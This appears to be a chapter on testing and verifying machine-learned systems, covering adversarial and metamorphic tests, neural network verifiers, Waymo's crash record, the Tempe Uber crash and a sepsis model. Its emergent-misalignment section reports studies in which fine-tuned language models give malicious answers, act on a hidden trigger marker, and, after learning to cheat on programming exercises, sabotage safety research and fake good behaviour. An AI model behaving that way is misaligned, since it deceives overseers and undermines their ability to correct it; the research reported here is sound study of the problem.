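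Many early defences didn't last. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers search during training for changes that fool the network and train it on them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified about 74% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, when attacked with changes of up to 8/255. Without an attack, the best networks get over 99% right. Researchers have studied this problem for more than ten years, and progress has been slow.

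Someone concerned only with accidents can reasonably focus less on adversarial examples and more on changes that occur naturally, since no attacker is altering the car's camera images and the pixels changed by rain are not chosen to cause the worst possible error.

The smallest of these is a shift by a few pixels. Salay and Czarnecki wanted to require that a one-pixel shift not change a network's answer. Many image networks fail this requirement because they save computation by keeping only every second value at several stages, and a one-pixel shift changes which values they keep. Richard Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, found that a standard network gave the same answer to two differently shifted versions of a photograph only about 89% of the time. Blurring the signals slightly before discarding values raised this to about 91% and made the network slightly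 more accurate.

Larger movements did more damage. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019) rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. With the worst combination of rotation and shift for each photograph, a standard network's accuracy fell from about three quarters to under a third. Random combinations reduced accuracy much less, just as random noise does less damage than noise chosen to cause errors.

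In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) tested networks that locate objects in street scenes and other photographs. Adding artificial snow, fog, blur and similar damage to the images cut the networks' performance to between 30% and 60% of its normal level. Training on pictures in many artistic styles substantially reduced this loss.

These 2019 figures describe the networks of their time. A network trained on more pictures can lose much less. BiT did so on pixelated photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' tests, though it still did far worse on those than on ordinary ones.

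Sahu and Carlan recommend routinely adding altered pictures to a test set, which doesn't reduce coverage because the originals stay in. They concede that a considerable number of possible inputs will remain untested, with no guarantee of how the system will behave on them. Perturbation tests can therefore find sudden changes in behaviour, but passing them doesn't prove that there are none.

### Metamorphic tests

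Most tests need someone to supply the right answer, but a metamorphic test compares the system's decisions on two versions of a scene. The tester changes the scene in a way that should either leave the decision unchanged or shift it in a known direction, then checks whether the new decision fits that expectation. Because nobody has to label either version, a computer can run thousands of these tests.

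Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, tried this on the part of Apollo that finds obstacles with laser ranging. Each measurement consists of more than 100,000 points. The researchers added a few random points *outside* the area that matters for driving, as dust or an insect might, and checked that the software still found at least as many obstacles inside it. They did this for 1,000 measurements:

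| Points added outside the driving area | Measurements in which obstacles disappeared |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

Ten stray points in 100,000 were enough to hide an obstacle in 2.7% of cases. Zhou and Sun reported this to Apollo's developers in March 2018, eight days before an Uber test car was involved in a fatal crash in Tempe. The Uber car ran different software.

Tian and colleagues applied the idea to cameras in *DeepTest* (2018). They added rain, fog and blur to road pictures, compared the steering angles that three networks chose before and after, and found thousands of inconsistencies. Because steering angles are never exactly equal, the researchers had to decide how large a difference to allow. A smaller limit catches more real errors but also flags more harmless variations.

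Open driving software was not much better in 2025. Li and colleagues note that an autopilot may pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, keeping all distances and speeds the same. In another of their examples, LMDrive, an autopilot that includes a language model, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point. When the researchers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car did not affect whether there was enough room to merge ahead of the first. Waiting was safe, so the fault was inconsistency and not a near-accident, but the first test result did not hold for a scene that differed only by an irrelevant car.

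Metamorphic tests have two weaknesses. A detector that misses a pedestrian both before and after the image is altered still passes, because its answers agree. The tester must also judge correctly whether the alteration should leave the decision unchanged. Fog should not affect how a car steers along a lane, but it should make the car slow down, so a test that expects the same output after fog is added can be valid for steering but not for speed.

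### Proving that nothing changes nearby

Instead of sampling the surroundings of an input, one can try to prove something about all of them. The usual property is local robustness. A classifier $f$ that gives each class $c$ a score $f_c$ is locally robust at an input $x$, within radius $\varepsilon$, if

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x')=\arg\max_c f_c(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\max_j|x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon.$$

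In words, changing each input value by at most $\varepsilon$, in any combination, can't change the answer. This rules out a jump inside a small box around $x$ without the need to know $L$ or test every point. It doesn't show that the answer at $x$ is right.

A program that tries to prove such a property is a verifier. Most networks that verifiers can handle use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two such units:

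$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never falls below 0. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so a verifier that treats them separately can show only that $y$ lies between $-0.5$ and 1. This neither proves the requirement nor reveals a violation, so the verifier splits the input range at 0.5. In the lower half, the second unit is always 0 and $y$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the upper half, the first unit gives at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so $y$ is again at least 0. Together, the two results prove the requirement for every $x$ in the range, including values that are never tested.

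Splitting every ReLU into its two cases produces too many combinations to check. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so 300 of them have $2^{300}$ combinations, a 91-digit number. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues made this manageable for one real application in *Reluplex* (2017). Their verifier extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the extended method lets a unit's input and output be inconsistent with each other and repairs them later. It splits a unit only when repairs don't resolve the inconsistency, so many units never need splitting.

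### ACAS Xu

The application was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes close. VerticalCAS, whose data the German Aerospace Center audited, similarly advises climbs and descents. The designers of ACAS Xu had calculated a table that scored five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. It held scores for each combination of distance, angle, heading, speeds, time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and previous advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The table took over two gigabytes, too much for the avionics, so researchers trained networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes.

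They trained one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time, which makes 45. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs. The engineers could check a network against the table at every entry, but the table contained nothing about what the network does between two entries. The Reluplex team therefore wrote ten properties that sensible advice should have everywhere in some region of the inputs. Here are six of them, with the results:

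| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
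| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

"Refuted" means that the verifier found a specific encounter where the network broke the rule, which an engineer can then replay. "Proved" covers every encounter in the region, which no amount of testing could do. However, Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs are not quite proofs in the mathematical sense.

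No neural network has come closer to the traceability of the braking rule than those covered by the table of results. A reviewer can read a requirement in English, see the region of inputs it covers, and know that it holds there for the actual weights. The networks might have seemed nearly ready to fly to someone who had read only the work published up to 2017.

But each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision results from a series of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, therefore examined the networks together with the aircraft they steer. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and worked backwards from collisions, looking for safe starting points from which the networks' advice would lead to one. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, pilots who obey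 at once, ideal turns and an intruder that only flies straight. They still found encounters that end in a collision, and confirmed them on the original networks without the division into cells.

The 2017 proofs still hold for the regions they cover. This result illustrates the difference between verification and validation. The networks met most of their written requirements, but nobody had written down the most important one, because it concerns the loop of network, aircraft and intruder rather than the network alone. The networks were an early prototype, so the result is not evidence against the ACAS Xu table or later versions.

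### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round, which took place in July. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. All 186 ACAS Xu problems are still in use, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In the original work, some of these problems took days and others never finished.

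The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. That is impressive, but the sizes of the networks and of the changes put it in proportion:

| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction, or stays in an expected range |
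| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class if each value moves by 1/255 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same class if the camera moves, for example, by 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16, an image network from 2014 | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class if one pixel, several or all change slightly |

A camera on a car at 50 km/h moves 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. A proof that held for camera movement of up to 0.01 millimetres in either direction would cover 0.02 millimetres. Covering a ten-metre approach to one pedestrian would therefore take half a million proofs, even if she kept still and the light did not change.

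VGG-16 was already the largest network by number of weights a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main part of the competition grew from 16 problem sets to 24 over the year, so the field is getting broader, but the largest network hasn't changed.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks, four of which are shown below. Each was tested on 10,000 pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes.

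| Pictures and largest change | Network | Right answer | Right answer, proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the best proven result covers about 35% of pictures, but the network that achieves it gets over 40% of unaltered pictures wrong. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained is much more accurate and withstood the known attacks on about 74% of pictures, but it comes with no guarantee. An assessor has to choose between them. In the first two rows, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one. But if all its undecided cases turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard one, so nobody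 knows which of the two is more robust.

Verifiers can also produce wrong results. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such results, partly because of a bug that its developer introduced at the last minute. α,β-CROWN had one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on the organisers' list, although its makers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

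The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network. They have no such check for a claimed proof, so they notice a false one only if another verifier finds a counterexample. One of their longer-term goals is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a manufacturer who submits a proof to a regulator also has to explain why the regulator should trust the verifier that produced it.

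### Why a pedestrian detector has no ten properties

Even if verifiers became a thousand times faster, the developers of a pedestrian detector would still not know what to prove. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are distances, angles and speeds, so "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" can be written as a set of ranges for those inputs. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write a rule that defines "a person is within 40 metres" in terms of them.

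Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem. It takes the label of one picture and requires the same label for all pictures very close to it. Applying this to object detection still takes some simplification. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a cut-down version of the well-known YOLO detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, and counts the property as proved if at least one of the boxes the network draws still has the right label. The result for each picture is a guarantee that covers only pictures a person couldn't tell apart from it, so it doesn't cover the same scene after a pedestrian has turned her head.

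Another way is to put a second network in front of the one under test. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set in which a generator draws a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network, so the property can again be stated in metres. If the vehicle is between two given distances, the estimate must be within a given range. Other researchers have done the same for a network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft, with the aircraft's position and heading as inputs to the combined network.

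It is a clever solution, and its proof covers every picture the generator can draw. But no verifier can establish whether the generator can draw everything a camera will record, so Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem has only moved from the specification to the generator. If the generator never learned to draw a trailer at dusk, the car may still misjudge the distance to one even though the proof holds.

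Proofs about sentences have a similar gap. In a set of problems on chatbot safety, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks the small network over a box, a range for each of the 30 numbers, that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which is by far the larger part of the system, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

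For now, engineers therefore have to rely mostly on perturbation and metamorphic tests to check perception. Proof suits later components, such as a unit that turns a reported distance and speed into advice, because their inputs have meanings that an engineer can write rules about.

### Cases that a retrained model newly fails

A verifier's proof, like a test result, applies only to one set of weights. If the developers retrain, they need to know what else changed, and they can't learn this from the average score. Suppose the old detector got 9,700 of 10,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 9,800. The new one may have fixed 100 failures and caused none, or fixed all 300 and caused 200 new ones. In the second case, it might have stopped missing people beside lamp posts but started missing cyclists, so the higher score doesn't show that it is safer.

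Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such new failures negative flips. They found that when a more accurate image network replaced an old one, it typically failed on a few per cent of the cases the old one had got right. Developers can reduce negative flips, but not eliminate them, by rewarding the new network during training for agreeing with the old one wherever the old one was right, or by averaging the answers of several networks.

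Counting negative flips takes only a picture-by-picture comparison. By the rule of three, if a retrained detector breaks none of 3,000 independent pictures that the old one got right, the rate of new failures is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover situations missing from those pictures. For small networks, proof may eventually help. The competition's new format for writing properties allows more than one network in the same property, so an engineer could ask whether an old and a new version ever give different advice in some region.

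Language models change in the same way from one release to the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, about the same as guessing. The June version had largely stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to. Both models are long obsolete, but anyone who builds on a model that somebody else updates still faces the risk of such changes.

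### Emergent misalignment

Language models provide striking evidence for Koopman and Wagner's warning about small changes to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. All the examples were about code.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the enslavement of humans or recommending crimes, while the original GPT-4o never did. This effect is called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in areas that the training never touched.

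A model trained on the same number of *secure* examples behaved normally, so further training on code did not cause the change in behaviour. When the researchers kept the insecure answers the same but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a lesson on security, the effect almost disappeared, so insecure code alone was not the cause either. The cause was apparently what the answers implied about whoever gave them.

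In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about half of the eight questions when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed this model, just as a tester who didn't know about the ChatGPT prompt would have passed the student model that mentioned wolves only under that prompt.

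The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. An open model from Alibaba gave malicious answers about 5% of the time to eight questions that the researchers had picked because they brought out interesting answers. The effect is not limited to one model or one method. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in models from three families by training them on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. The effect appeared in up to 40% of answers and, unlike the love of wolves in the subliminal-learning experiments, also occurred when they trained all of a model's weights. They found that the change happened abruptly, within a short stretch of the training run.

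A sudden change in behaviour can also arise without anyone choosing bad examples. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model which had learned to cheat on the company's real programming exercises then sabotaged safety research and faked good behaviour. They had told the model beforehand how such cheating works, which made the cheating more likely. Ordinary safety training with chat-like questions then made the model behave well on chat-like tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. Repeating only the chat tests after that training would have missed the remaining problem.

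The effect seems easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's good behaviour. They also found that an internal feature they associated with a "toxic persona" became active in the misaligned models. They already knew which models were misaligned, so it is less clear how well such a feature would detect misalignment that no one had noticed.

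Most small changes to training data probably have much milder effects than this, since the 6,000 examples all trained the model towards the same behaviour and training on secure code did no harm. Adding a few hundred pictures of wheelchair users will not necessarily make a pedestrian detector miss cyclists. But a developer testing the effects of training on insecure code would probably not think to ask the model about enslaving humans. Rerunning only the tests related to a change assumes that the change won't affect unrelated behaviour, and that assumption has already proved false for language models.

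## Records from deployed systems and accident investigations

When an update changes a model in a way that no test covers, its users are often the first to notice. Records from deployed systems can therefore reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. These records include statistics on how often a system fails and investigations into why a particular failure happened.

### Waymo's crash record

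US companies have to report crashes of their self-driving cars to the government, but not how far the cars drive. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its cars with human drivers on city streets in the same areas. These are its results for 220.6 million miles in five areas, through March 2026:

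| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |

The counts are calculated from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts and account only for random variation in the number of Waymo's own crashes. For example, three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. In September, Waymo reported similar figures for about 270 million miles, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

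The comparison depends on the human crash rates, which Waymo calculates from police reports on passenger cars in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. The weighting matters because human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles where Waymo drives in San Francisco, but 2.42 in Los Angeles. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

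Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because a federal study estimated that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, since the reduction would be 73% without it instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still gives 82%, so the adjustment does not explain the result.

A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles addressed the part about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober,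 attentive drivers, because nobody records how far they drive.

Waymo's staff did most of this work, but others can check it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study that applies the method to the first 56.7 million miles, and Waymo publishes the data behind each update. IIHS did its own analysis of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026). In Austin, however, it found a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's own table shows 79% fewer injury crashes there. The two results don't contradict each other, because Waymo's figure covers a longer period and only injury crashes, but they show how much the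 result for one city can depend on which crashes are counted.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for them because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average about 2.4 deaths over this distance, with a 9% chance of none. The risk of death could be inferred from injuries instead, but only by assuming that Waymo's crashes turn deadly about as often as human drivers' crashes do. That assumption would be false for a car that handles everyday traffic very well but has a rare fault at high speed.

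### How far a good record carries over

The best argument for judging a system by its record is that the record covers the sensors, the software, the remote staff and the behaviour of other drivers together, in a mix of situations that no tester selected. Evaluators can also count how many pedestrians a system hits without explaining how its network recognises them.

Waymo's record has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The figure was 82% after thirty times that distance, during which Waymo updated its software many times and expanded to several new cities. If updates often made the cars much worse, the reduction should have shrunk.

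A bad update can go unnoticed when the average crash rate is stable. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because there would be too few to assess each version separately. Its cars drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. An update that made them as dangerous as human drivers would have caused about eleven serious crashes in that time, and Waymo would certainly have noticed. An update that doubled the cars' own rate of serious crashes would have raised the expected number from 0.7 to 1.4, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

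New cities pose a similar problem. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where it has driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, with a 29% chance of having none. Confidence in Waymo's safety in Atlanta therefore comes mostly from the other cities, and an assessor has to explain why their results should apply to Atlanta.

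Rare conditions can stay out of the record for a long time. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. In May it had to recall its cars because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US regulator for vehicle safety.)

Waymo decides before release whether an update is safe enough, using a process separate from its crash record. It treats the crash statistics as a later check on that process.

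A count of crashes also doesn't show whether a car drove sensibly. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the statistics count this as one injury crash. As Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time.

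### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains one of the most detailed public accounts of how a self-driving system failed.

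Uber's software gave every object it detected a class, such as vehicle or bicycle. It then predicted where the object would go, using the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For the woman in Tempe, this produced the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
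| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. The software could have calculated her path from her successive positions, but each time it changed her class, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It also assumed that anything in the class "other" was stationary.

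The software had no provision for pedestrians who might want to cross the road where there was no crossing. It could still predict such a path from a pedestrian's movement, but only as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. By the time it ended, the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow down gently in such cases, without braking hard to soften the impact. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided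 her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

People often cite Tempe as a failure of machine learning, but most of the faults were in ordinary engineering:

| Fault | Origin | What Uber did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The class kept changing | Probably learned | New software classified her correctly in a simulation |
| A new class erased her earlier positions | Programmed | The software keeps them |
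| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing mid-block | Programmed | Uber added one |
| The brakes waited for a second | Programmed | Uber removed the delay |
| No hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Programmed | The software brakes anyway |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Design decision | It stays on |

The NTSB doesn't describe how Uber built the classifier, so "probably learned" is an inference from its general remark that such systems rely on machine learning. A reviewer could have read and challenged everything else in the middle column before the crash. Uber's test drivers had reported people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared drivers for them. Uber knew of the hazard but had not turned it into a software requirement. Traceability should expose this kind of gap, so the Tempe crash is evidence for that older discipline at least as much as it is evidence about the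 limits of learned models.

The learned classifier still matters because of how it interacted with the rest of the system. Erasing an object's history after a change of class does little harm if classes rarely change. Nobody could guarantee that the classifier would rarely change them, and its output switched back and forth while the scene changed smoothly. Engineers can test for this weakness without understanding the classifier. They can take a recorded crossing, keep the positions, scramble the classes, and check whether the software still predicts that the person will reach the car's lane.

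The NTSB, however, named the probable cause as the test driver watching her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, which helps explain why a driver would stop watching. Those trips revealed little about the fatal combination of faults.

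After the changes, Uber simulated the crash again. The new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the changes work for the accident that prompted them, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would brake in time for a person who crosses at another angle or pushes a pram.

### School buses and an incomplete repair

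Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver switches the lights off. This requirement is easy to write down, so Waymo's attempts to meet it are a good test of whether a developer can repair a machine-learned system and then show that the repair worked.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 similar violations by Waymo cars. According to The Robot Report, five of these happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software to fix the problem.

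Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November. Waymo announced a formal recall in early December. It said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, and declined the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

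NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. The defect was therefore more than a failure to notice buses. The report also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. This suggests a deliberate rule may have been involved, but the report doesn't separate the learned parts of the system from the programmed ones.

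By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 violations, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four since the November update. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on one of them. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

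Replaying the car's camera images through the new software might have revealed no fault, because the car stopped and sent a sensible question to the remote staff. One of them made the mistake, and a test of the software would have left that person out. Fixing the system has to include the remote staff too, covering what they see on their screens and how long they have to answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the violations the agency knows of happened after the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

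Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software repair. The later violations prove that the repair was incomplete, but they don't show whether it helped, or by how much. About a year had passed since the repair, and Waymo's weekly mileage had nearly doubled by the spring, so the cars met far more buses after the repair than in the months before it. Schools and police were also watching more closely. Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the agency's published filing does not disclose the total.

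Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation and the police act on it, so Waymo's cars may have committed violations during the eight months without citations. Waymo's chief safety officer also said in January that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the comparison means little without a count of how often each group meets a stopped bus.

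Waymo could count its cars' encounters with school buses, which it says number in the thousands every week. If there were 2,000 a week and the corrected software still failed once in 3,000 encounters, the fleet would have had an even chance of getting through its first week without a violation, and everyone might have concluded that the repair had worked. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate was below one in 3,000 takes 9,000 encounters without a violation, or four and a half weeks of school. Waymo could have announced such a target along with the update, and kept its cars away from buses until supervised drives had met it. Without a target set in advance, the company and its critics can each choose the months of data that support their case.

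None of the Austin violations caused a collision, so Waymo's crash statistics don't include them, even though a child could have stepped out from behind any of those buses.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Waymo's record is useful because somebody measures it. But a system can be in use for years without producing any evidence, as happened with a program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built it from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic told them to expect an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

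Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold their hospital used, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
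| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight alarms were false. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Choosing another threshold would change the numbers in the table but would not raise the AUC.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a follow-up by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggests a reason. It tested how well the model did before doctors suspected anything. The model's AUC was 0.62 when all scores were counted up to the point where a patient met the definition of sepsis. When the count stopped as soon as a doctor ordered a blood test for infection, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The model apparently relied heavily on signs that doctors were already worried. Like the chest drains in the X-ray studies, this shortcut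 fails for the patients who most need a warning.

The model had also performed badly when its patients changed suddenly with the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020. Its alarms rose by 43% across 24 hospitals while the number of patients fell by about a third, and Michigan switched it off.

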